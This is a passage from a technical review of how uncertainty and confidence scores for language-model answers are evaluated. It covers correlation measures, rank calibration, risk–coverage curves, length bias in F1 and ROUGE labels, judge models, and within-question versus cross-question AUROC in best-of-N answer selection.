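| Perplexity | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Perplexity does worst because the last answer has a value of 20 while the others are between 1 and 2.3, so one point largely determines the line. All three forms put the answers in the same order, so a system that rejects the least certain ones would reject the same answers with any of them. Pearson correlations alone could therefore make one form look better than another when the difference is only in the units.

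Spearman is usually the safer choice for uncertainty scores, though it ignores how far apart answers are in score or F1. Pearson is more useful for checking whether quality rises steadily with confidence, once the score has been converted to expected F1. Even then, it doesn't detect a constant error. Score A, for example, had a perfect correlation and an average of 0.97.

### Correlation across datasets

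Some papers calculate an average confidence and an average accuracy for each dataset, and then correlate the averages. The number of data points is then the number of datasets, which is often small. A correlation of $r$ over $n$ points has an approximate 95% interval of

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For $r = 0.6$ over ten datasets, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. The same correlation over 1,000 separate answers has an interval of 0.56 to 0.64. Using 1,000 answers in each of the ten datasets makes each average more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only ten points.

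In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) used token entropy to estimate a model's accuracy on whole datasets. They summarized the top-20 entropies of each answer and trained a classifier on labelled answers from two sets of science or mathematics questions. They then averaged the classifier's predictions over each of eight other sets. The table shows results for three of their nine models and two pairs of training sets. One pair combined easy and very hard questions, and the other had two sets of medium difficulty.

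| Model | Mean error, easy and hard | Correlation, easy and hard | Mean error, medium | Correlation, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.94 |

For Phi-3.5-mini, the error tripled while the correlation stayed at 0.99. For the other two models, the medium training sets gave higher correlations but worse accuracy estimates, so selecting training sets by correlation would have produced less accurate estimates for both.

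A score that accurately estimates performance on a dataset may also be poor at identifying which answers are right. For example, a score could give every question in an easy set 0.9 and every question in a hard set 0.3. If those are the true accuracies, its averages are perfect, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either set. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found almost no relationship between the two abilities in their data. Differences in the AUROC for individual answers explained only 0.5% of the variation in the error of dataset estimates with one pair of training sets, and 9.7% with the other. Some dataset estimates were accurate even though the AUROC was near 0.5, because the errors on individual answers cancelled out in the average.

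They also tried the method on real chatbot conversations in 11 categories, using a judging model's scores instead of marking answers right or wrong. The correlation between estimated and judged quality ranged from −0.22 to 0.91 across the nine models. The interval excluded zero for only four models. Two of the others had a correlation of 0.54, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.86.

For those four, categories with higher average entropy got better quality scores, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.94. This is likely because tasks such as creative writing allow many good continuations, which raises entropy, while the judge may give lower scores in categories with one right answer. In the science and mathematics questions, by contrast, wrong answers tended to have higher entropy. A strong correlation across categories can therefore have the opposite sign from the one needed to find bad answers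 within a category.

### Rank calibration

Huang, Li and colleagues proposed a measure that needs neither a cut-off nor a score on a probability scale. Let $U$ be the uncertainty of an answer and $A$ its quality, such as F1. The average quality at uncertainty $u$ is $\text{reg}(u) = \mathbb{E}[A \mid U = u]$. A score is rank-calibrated if average quality always falls as uncertainty rises. An answer in the lowest 10% for uncertainty should then come from the top 10% for expected quality. The rank-calibration error measures how far a score is from this:

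$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\Big[\big|\,P(\text{reg}(U') \ge \text{reg}(U)) - P(U' \le U)\,\big|\Big]$$

Here $U'$ is the uncertainty of another randomly drawn answer. In practice one sorts the answers by uncertainty, divides them into bins of equal size and compares the ranks of the bins. This example has five bins:

| Bin, from least to most uncertain | Mean F1 | Share of other bins with lower uncertainty | Share of other bins with higher F1 | Difference |
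|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The rank-calibration error is the average difference, 0.10. Bins 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, so a system that rejected the most uncertain answers first would throw out the answers in bin 4 before the worse ones in bin 3.

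Huang, Li and colleagues also prove that, when answers are simply right or wrong, a score is rank-calibrated exactly when some strictly decreasing function can turn it into a perfectly calibrated probability. A fitted monotone curve therefore can't fully calibrate a score if average quality goes up and down as uncertainty rises. They suggest histogram binning instead, which replaces each score with the average quality of its bin and can therefore change the order of the bins. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, with ROUGE as the measure of quality, this reduced the rank-calibration error of semantic entropy from 0.059 to 0.026.

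The best score depended on the questions. These are the errors for Llama 2 7B Chat, again with ROUGE:

| Question set | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| SQuAD | 0.053 | 0.210 |
| Natural Questions | 0.211 | 0.069 |

Sequence probability ordered the bins better on two sets and much worse on the third.

Rank-calibration error uses only the order of the bins, so it doesn't measure how much F1 differs between them. With every bin in order, the error would be 0 whether mean F1 fell from 0.52 in the most certain bin to 0.48 in the least certain, or from 1 to 0, although only the second uncertainty score would be useful for rejecting answers. An uninformative score has an error of 0.5 in theory, but in a real sample noise would put the bins in a random order, and with many bins the error would be about 0.33. Rank calibration is therefore a good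 check on whether uncertainty means the same thing at every level, but the table of mean F1 by bin is more informative than the single number.

### Choosing which answers to accept

A risk–coverage curve directly tests how well a score helps a system decide which answers to accept and which to reject. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them (or 1 minus their mean F1). Two scores with the same correlation with F1 can have very different curves.

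Suppose two of ten answers are wrong. When the answers are ranked from most to least confident, the wrong ones come third and tenth under score C, and sixth and seventh under score D. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.625 and a Spearman correlation of 0.17.

| Coverage | Errors with score C | Errors with score D |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 90% | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Score D is better for someone who can check half the answers by hand, and score C is better for someone who can check only one in ten. The prediction-rejection ratio averages over all levels of coverage. By the calculation used earlier, it is 0.52 for D and 0.28 for C. C's ratio is lower because its confident error stays in the accepted set through almost the whole procedure. The ratio is useful for comparing scores when the coverage isn't known in advance, and it can be calculated from F1 directly, without a cut-off.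 When the coverage is known, the point on the risk–coverage curve at that coverage is a better guide.

The choice among such measures can affect the conclusion. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) compared evaluation metrics across several languages. The metrics for discrimination largely gave similar results, but those for selective prediction differed the most, both from one another and between languages.

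Ties in the confidence score cause a further problem, which Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé of Amazon studied in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews, shopping queries and questions by topic. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage for one set of film reviews, it used only eight different values, and more than half its answers got exactly 95%. A system can't reject part of a tied group without choosing at random, so the curve of accuracy against rejection has only a few real points.

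Many programs join these points with straight lines, and by convention the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything. Suppose 80% of the answers share the highest confidence and 70% of those are right. A straight line from that point rises from 0.70 to 1.00. This adds 0.12 to the area under the curve for levels of accuracy that no threshold can reach. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy at 0.70 until the next real threshold. The table gives the area under the curve with both methods, averaged over four datasets.

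| Score | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, best of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Mean stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among samples drops from first place to last. Token probability, which has hardly any ties, keeps its value and rises from last to third. A comparison using straight lines would therefore have made token probability look worst, because it was the only score the method didn't inflate.

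The token probability is still not a strong score. Its AUROC was only 0.623, below the 0.661 of the stated confidence, although it did better on the stepwise area. Merdjanovska and colleagues got a better result by combining the two. When the model writes a confidence such as "95", they average over the digits it could have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This raised the area to 0.736 and the AUROC to 0.670, and on the film reviews it produced 630 different values instead of eight. To get at least 98% accuracy on those reviews, a user had to reject 39.7% of the answers with the original stated confidences, but only 28.1% with the weighted version.

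### What to report beside a correlation

A correlation with F1 is more useful when a paper also gives:

- the number of answers, the share with an F1 of exactly 0 or 1, and the number of clear errors;
- a confidence interval, with the number of datasets as the sample size if the correlation is across datasets;
- the AUROC at several F1 cut-offs, or with a different correctness function;
- mean F1 at each level of the score, and the calibration error after fitting a curve on separate questions;
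- a risk–coverage curve, with the number of distinct score values and the treatment of ties;
- the share of wrong answers that get a confidence above a fixed level such as 80%, a measure that Liang and colleagues list among the less common ones.

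## When the uncertainty score and the F1 metric share a bias

Part of the reported link between uncertainty and answer quality may come from the evaluation. Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer. F1 falls too, because each extra word that isn't in the reference lowers precision. ROUGE-L F1, which uses the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, has the same weakness. A long answer therefore tends to get low confidence and low measured quality even if it is correct.

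Suppose a model answers four questions correctly, and every word is a single token with a probability of 0.90.

| Reference | Answer | Sequence probability | F1 | Label with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 0.90 | 1.00 | right |
| Pablo Picasso | Pablo Picasso | 0.81 | 1.00 | right |
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 0.53 | 0.33 | wrong |
| 1969 | The first Moon landing took place in 1969 | 0.43 | 0.25 | wrong |

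Sequence probability ranks both answers labelled right above both labelled wrong, so it gets a perfect AUROC of 1.00, even though all four answers are correct. The mean log-probability is −0.105 for all four answers, so its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance.

### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how labelling errors affect AUROC. Let $A$ be the AUROC with true labels, $a$ the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Suppose the errors are independent of the uncertainty score, so that mislabelled right answers have the same scores on average as other right answers, and likewise for wrong ones. Their result then simplifies to

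$$\hat{A} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. Both values move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same as long as $a + b$ is greater than 1. Only the ranking is unbiased, although Santilli and colleagues call this estimate noisy but unbiased in the main text.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar formula for labels that flip at random with probability $p$. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2p$, so with 10% of labels flipped, 0.80 becomes 0.74. This formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 90% of the answers are right and 10% of labels are flipped, half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and the first formula gives 0.65. Random labelling errors therefore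 shrink the distance from 0.5 more when the model is very accurate.

Errors that depend on the score can change the order. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, with 25 in each cell of this table:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong | 25 | 25 |

An F1 cut-off labels the 25 long correct answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. One uncertainty score is the length of the answer. Another is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.80.

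| Score | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with F1 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Informative score | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The useless score now looks much better than the useful one. More data would not fix this, because the error comes from the labels.

Santilli and colleagues conclude that AUROC is too high whenever confident answers are more likely to be wrongly marked correct. They prove the slightly weaker claim that AUROC is higher than it would be with the same number of independent errors. The measured AUROC can still be below the true value. If the true AUROC is 1, for example, no labelling error can raise it.

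Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have a similar effect to length, since they lower token probabilities and may also reduce overlap with the reference.

### How the rankings change

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using eight uncertainty scores on four models with about 7 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. They prompted the models to answer in a brief but complete sentence, then labelled the answers with seven correctness functions, including F1, ROUGE, comparisons of text vectors and language models used as judges.

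The ranking of the uncertainty scores depended on the correctness function, and sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes moved the most. Two baselines that only counted the tokens or characters in the answer were competitive with the real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or text embeddings, but ranked last when models judged the answers.

Four people then checked each of 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. The judging models that agreed with them best were a larger Qwen model, prompted to compare the answer with the reference, and AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall came next. It doesn't penalize extra words, but a model could exploit that by listing several answers.

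Ilia and Aziz provide further evidence, although they don't present it as a test of length bias. They ranked seven scores using human labels, then checked where automatic correctness functions ranked the best one. They did this for 12 combinations of model and question set, with 100 questions in each. The table groups the combinations by the type of score that was best according to the human labels. "Good" and "poor" describe how well a correctness function matched those labels.

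| Best score by human labels | Combinations | Average rank with good functions | Average rank with poor functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, with or without length normalization | 3 | 1.5 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Any other score | 9 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 4.4 to 6.4 |

Ilia and Aziz conclude that labelling errors hurt the most informative scores most. Their figures suggest that sequence probability is an exception, since it stayed near the top even with poor labels. A bias toward short answers in both the score and the labels would explain this, because the poor labelling functions included exact match, which rejects a full sentence when the reference is a single name. Three combinations are too few to be sure, though.

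Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing a correctness function that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty scores and counted how often each ranked in the top three. They first measured correctness with an average over several judging models, then with whichever correctness function most favoured each score.

| Score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable function |
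|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Sequence probability of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Picking the best of many noisy results would raise these numbers even without a shared bias, so the table shows how much room there is for manipulation, not the effect of length. Some of the disagreement between functions comes from how a widely used program scores short texts. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it gives a score of zero whenever either text has fewer than two words (for ROUGE-2) or four words (for BLEU, another overlap measure), and most of the reference answers had only one or two words.

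### Re-evaluating hallucination detectors

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much published methods depend on ROUGE. They labelled two models' answers to questions from three datasets, once using ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three datasets. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ.

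| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The largest drop was for Mistral's perplexity on Natural Questions, from 0.852 with ROUGE to 0.584 with the judge. The paper calls this a 45.9% fall, but it divides the difference by the lower value; relative to the ROUGE result, the fall is 31%. ROUGE doesn't inflate every result, since perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher with the judge on Llama. EigenScore scored lower with the judge on both models, and it also correlated strongly with length (0.83 and 0.89).

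Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. About 60% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations were right, compared with 26% of those the judge marked as hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues chose the sample to include many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary answers.

Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. With four repetitions, the AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964. This is strong evidence that length can drive the measured result, but how it does so for perplexity is less clear. They report a correlation of −0.42 between length and perplexity for Mistral, so its longer answers tended to look more confident. Since ROUGE penalizes long answers, this should lower the AUROC rather than raise it. They don't explain the conflict, and the correlation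 may have been measured with a different prompt.

Labelling answers by word overlap, as F1 does, can also make an uncertainty score look worse than it is. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, tested the sequence probability of the greedy answer on a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. For short answers, its AUROC was 0.681 with F1 labels, but 0.778 and 0.723 with labels from two judge models. Short answers leave little room for length bias, so random labelling errors may have moved the F1 result towards 0.5.

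### Correcting for length

The simplest remedy is a length-normalized score such as the mean log-probability. This removes the problem completely in the four-answer example, where every token has the same probability, but token probabilities vary in real answers. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how uncertainty changed with length in translations, summaries and mathematics answers. Uncertainty rose with length when measured by sequence probability. It fell, though less steeply, when measured by perplexity or mean token entropy, which means that length normalization had overcorrected. With Llama 3.1 8B translating from German to English, the slopes were 0.45 for sequence probability, −0.08 for perplexity and −0.11 for mean token entropy.

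They propose fitting a straight line that predicts uncertainty $u$ from length $L$, and subtracting the prediction:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

Suppose the fitted line is $0.1L + 0.2$. A ten-token answer with an uncertainty of 1.1 is 0.1 below the line, and a two-token answer with an uncertainty of 0.5 is 0.1 above it. After the correction, the short answer has the higher uncertainty.

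The correction works well when length is unrelated to quality, which was roughly true of the translations. It raised the prediction-rejection ratio for translation by an average of 0.09 for sequence probability, 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean token entropy, with quality measured by COMET, a model that scores translations.

In other tasks, length does indicate quality. Harder mathematics problems need longer solutions, and longer solutions were more often wrong. Removing the whole effect of length would lose this information, so Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and add that part of the effect back. This requires some labelled answers. On the mathematics problems, the method improved perplexity by 0.09 but didn't improve sequence probability, perhaps because longer solutions already had lower sequence probability.

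Length can also be informative in question answering. When Janiak and colleagues used the judge's labels and showed the models five example answers, the length of a single Mistral answer had a mean AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, perplexity did better, with 0.784 compared with 0.671 for length. The judge-based results of Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest that length is informative. Answer length ranked in the top three of 14 scores 31% of the time, compared with 21% for a random ordering. Length baselines therefore don't always come last, although they did in the study by Santilli and colleagues.

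A length baseline is useful whether word count works because the labels are biased or because wrong answers really are longer. If an uncertainty score does no better than word count, there is no evidence that it adds information beyond length.

Ielanskyi and colleagues report that length normalization hurt performance in nearly all their tests. In their question-answering results, however, length-normalized semantic entropy ranked in the top three 56% of the time when labels were averaged over judges, compared with only 13% for the ordinary version.

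### Judging models and their limits

A judging model can accept "The capital of France is Paris" when the reference is "Paris", which removes the main source of length bias. Whether it does depends on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared judging models with human labels on 900 answers. One prompt told the judge to reject anything the reference didn't support. Another told it to reject only contradictions and false claims, the standard the human annotators used. The table gives Cohen's kappa for Mistral's 300 answers, where 0 is chance agreement with the human labels and 1 is perfect agreement.

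| Judge | Must be supported by the reference | Must be factually correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 answers that the human annotator had accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied nearly the same instruction much more loosely, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily safer. ROUGE-L reached 0.39 on these answers after its cut-off was tuned. Two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on a sample from all three answering models.

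The first prompt can bring back the bias against long answers. When Valjakka and colleagues removed extra details from answers, the share of correct answers that the judge rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A study could therefore replace F1 with an advanced judging model and still penalize long answers.

Judges also vary from one run to the next. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between published methods. Calculating the AUROC separately with four judges and averaging the results roughly halved this deviation, and using more than about ten judgements per answer brought little further improvement. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges make. Judging is cheap because each verdict is only a few tokens long, and all the verdicts in the study cost about $40.

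Shared errors are most likely when the same model both answers and judges. Suppose a model wrongly treats two names as belonging to the same person. It may give one name with high probability and then, as the judge, mark it as matching the reference answer, which is the other name. The wrong answer then counts as confident and correct, which raises the AUROC. Santilli and colleagues warn about this case, though they expect the effect to be small if such errors are rare. Their own prompted judge came from the same family as the model whose answers people checked.

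*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* takes two precautions. Its judges may only compare an answer with the reference, not assess for themselves whether the answer is true. Its trained method learns from a Qwen judge's labels and is tested on a Llama judge's labels, so it can't score well merely by learning patterns specific to the Qwen judge.

Some tasks need no judge because a program can run tests on computer code or check whether a text obeys a rule, such as a required number of words. Ielanskyi and colleagues used a writing task with such a rule to check the judges themselves. Most judges ranked the uncertainty scores quite differently from the exact check, because a text could obey the rule without resembling the reference. Only the largest judges came close to the exact check's ranking, and they needed an adapted prompt.

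Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider it circular to use one model to validate another's uncertainty. They recommend splitting answers into separate facts and verifying each one. Valjakka and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle what counts as an error, since a judge could reject every true detail that the reference doesn't mention.

People therefore need to check at least a sample of the labels. Of the 61 papers with automatic labels that Ilia and Aziz surveyed, only 14 did so. Measuring how often an automatic judge agrees with people isn't enough, because two judges that are each wrong on 10% of the answers can affect the ranking of uncertainty scores very differently. Random errors should preserve the ranking, but errors only on long answers may change it. Ilia and Aziz recommend also calculating every score's AUROC with human labels and comparing the two rankings.

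## Separating hard questions from wrong answers

Even with perfect labels, a high AUROC may show only that a score separates easy questions from hard ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* with two questions that a model answers ten times each.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
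| Question 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The twenty answers form 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 81 pairs, the right answer comes from question 1 and the wrong one from question 2, so the right answer has the higher score. In one pair, the wrong answer has the higher score because the questions are reversed. The other 18 pairs each contain two answers to the same question, which have equal scores. Counting a tie as half gives a pooled AUROC of (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each question, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

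How much this matters depends on how the score is used. It helps someone who has one answer to each of many questions and wants to know which to check, since the answer to question 2 is worth checking. It doesn't help someone choose the right answer from ten answers to question 2. Most of the studies described so far scored one answer per question, so every pair of answers behind their AUROC figures came from two different questions. The figures are good evidence of how well the score identifies questions to check, but they provide little evidence of how well it identifies the right answer among several to the same question.

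### Two measures on the same answers

Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The models answered 258 questions 512 times each. Sixty questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The researchers computed four scores from the 20 most likely tokens at each position and averaged them over the whole response. The scores were the logit gap between the first and twentieth tokens, self-certainty, negative token entropy and the log-probability of the most likely token.

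They judged each score in two ways. The within-question AUROC is calculated separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers, then averaged across those questions. The cross-question index uses each question's average score over all its answers and compares pairs of questions that the model answers with different accuracy. It is the share of pairs in which the question with the higher accuracy has the higher average score. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

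| Score | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question index | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.799 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.797 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.707 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 | 0.697 |

The cross-question index was higher than the within-question index in all 60 combinations of model, question set and score. The within-question index varied a lot between models. For the logit gap, it ranged from 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.674 for Qwen3-8B. For maximum log-probability, it was clearly better than guessing only for the smaller Gemma model (0.667), and was between 0.471 and 0.508 for the other four models.

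The pooled AUROC hides this weakness because it is a weighted average of two kinds of pair:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of same-question pairs that the score ranks correctly, $A_{\text{diff}}$ is the share for pairs from different questions, and $N$ is the number of pairs of each kind. If every question has the same number of answers, same-question pairs make up at most $1/Q$ of all pairs, where $Q$ is the number of questions. That is 3.3% for an AIME set of 30 questions and 0.5% for GPQA-Diamond. In the actual data, same-question pairs made up 1% on average. For the logit gap, $A_{\text{same}}$ was 0.583 and $A_{\text{diff}}$ was 0.801, so the pooled value was 0.799. Even ranking every same-question pair correctly would have raised the pooled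 value by only about 0.004.

### How secure the difference is

Part of the gap between the two measures comes from which questions each one includes. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, has no right–wrong pairs, so the within-question AUROC excludes it. The cross-question index still includes these extreme questions, which are probably the easiest to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues removed them from both measures, leaving 865 of 1,290 model–question combinations, the logit gap's cross-question index fell from 0.740 to 0.666. The difference between it and the within-question AUROC shrank to 0.051, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.112. For the larger Gemma model, the cross-question index was lower than the within-question AUROC (0.498 against 0.568), though with a very wide interval. For entropy and maximum log-probability, the cross-question index remained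 higher, with intervals that excluded zero.

The cross-question index also benefits from averaging, because it compares means over hundreds of answers, while the within-question AUROC compares single answers, which are noisier. Someone who generates one answer per question would get a rougher estimate of difficulty than the index suggests.

So it is uncertain whether the better scores rank questions more accurately than they rank answers once the extreme questions are removed. Either way, the scores are weak at separating right answers from wrong ones within a question. At an AUROC of 0.615, a wrong answer outscores a right answer to the same question almost 40% of the time.

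### What else moves the score

Some of the variation in certainty comes from the kind of text a response contains. Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens by their characters and averaged the logit gap for each type:

| Type of token | Mean logit gap |
|---|---|
| Words and parts of words | 14.6 |
| Formatting and punctuation | 18.5 |
| Mathematical symbols | 19.6 |
| Digits | 23.1 |

Suppose one response is 60% words and 40% digits, and another is 80% words and 20% digits. With these averages, the first scores 18.0 and the second 16.3, although the model's certainty about each type of token is the same in both.

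A token's position within a word also matters, as in the earlier example of a five-token surname. In two-token words, the mean logit gap is 15.1 for the first token and 21.4 for the second.

Correcting for this helps only slightly. Leaving out digits and a small group of unclassified tokens raised the logit gap's within-question AUROC by 0.008, and counting only the first piece of each word or number raised it by 0.003. Different answers to the same question may contain a similar mix of tokens, which would leave little to correct.

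### Difficulty early, correctness late

The two kinds of information also sit in different parts of a response. These are the results for the logit gap:

| Part scored | Cross-question index | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole response | 0.740 | 0.615 |

The first 1,000 tokens are nearly as good as the whole response for ranking questions, and even the first 500 reach 0.691. But they don't help predict which attempt at a question will succeed. This makes sense if the openings of different attempts mostly reflect the question they share, and the attempts go right or wrong later.

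The within-question signal was strongest in the last 5% of the response, with an AUROC of 0.651. Removing the final answer's tokens from the last 1,000 tokens still left an AUROC of 0.628, so the signal doesn't come only from those tokens. Averaging over the whole response dilutes the signal, most of all for the weaker scores. The AUROC for maximum log-probability rose from 0.528 to 0.585 when Zhou and colleagues used only the last 1,000 tokens. For the larger Gemma model, however, the logit gap did better over the whole response.

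### Choosing one answer from many

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and keep the best. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) proposes keeping the answer with the highest self-certainty. In the paper's histogram of answers to a set of mathematics problems, right answers have higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. But the histogram pools answers to different problems, so the difference could arise simply because the model is more certain, and more often right, on easier problems. The paper's selection results are better evidence because selection compares only answers to the same question.

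They sampled up to 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of mathematics and code-reasoning questions. Taking the first usable answer gave a mean accuracy of 47.9%, and taking the one with the highest self-certainty gave 52.7%, so self-certainty contains some information about which answer is right. But majority voting, which ignores the probabilities and picks the most frequent answer, reached 56.2%. In tests by Zhou and colleagues with 256 answers per question, selection by self-certainty scored 73.9% and majority voting 78.7%.

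Selecting answers by self-certainty is vulnerable to outliers. Kang and colleagues also tried grouping identical answers and picking the group with the highest average self-certainty. On one set of mathematics problems, this method's accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64. More samples produce more rare wrong answers, and a single unusually high score is enough for one of them to be picked.

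### Weighting the votes

The obvious compromise is to let every answer vote but give more weight to the confident ones. Kang and colleagues rank the $N$ answers by self-certainty and give the answer at rank $r$

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes. With $p = 0$ this is majority voting, and with a very large $p$ the top-ranked answer always wins. The best setting raised mean accuracy from 56.15% to 56.51%.

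Such a small gain doesn't by itself prove that the ranking is poor. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four of five answers agree on the same wrong result. Suppose the right answer has a score of 2 and each wrong one a score of 1. The ranking is perfect, but if the scores are counted as votes, the wrong result wins by 4 to 2. With the formula above, it still wins by 10 to 5 at $p = 1$ and by 30 to 25 at $p = 2$, but loses by 125 to 100 at $p = 3$. A high $p$ corrects the result here by giving one answer more weight than the other four combined, which is also what makes selection fragile.

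*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, a method that can discard the less confident responses before the vote. It measures confidence as top-T self-certainty over stretches of a response, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident windows. The table gives accuracy in percent with 512 responses per question.

| Model | Competition (2025) | Majority vote | Votes weighted by mean confidence | Top 10% by confidence in the last 2,048 tokens |
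|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting by mean confidence changed results by at most 0.4 points across the 14 combinations of model and question set in Fu and colleagues' main comparison. The filter had much larger effects, both good and bad. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the gain of 14.3 points for DeepSeek-8B amounts to about four problems and the loss of 4.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B to about one. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong reasoning, which they name as a key limitation.

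DeepConf can also stop a response once its confidence drops below a threshold. On the competition problems, the stricter version cut the number of generated tokens by 44–85% and changed accuracy by −0.9 to +7.8 points. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on their own models and questions, it reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for majority voting over 256 responses.

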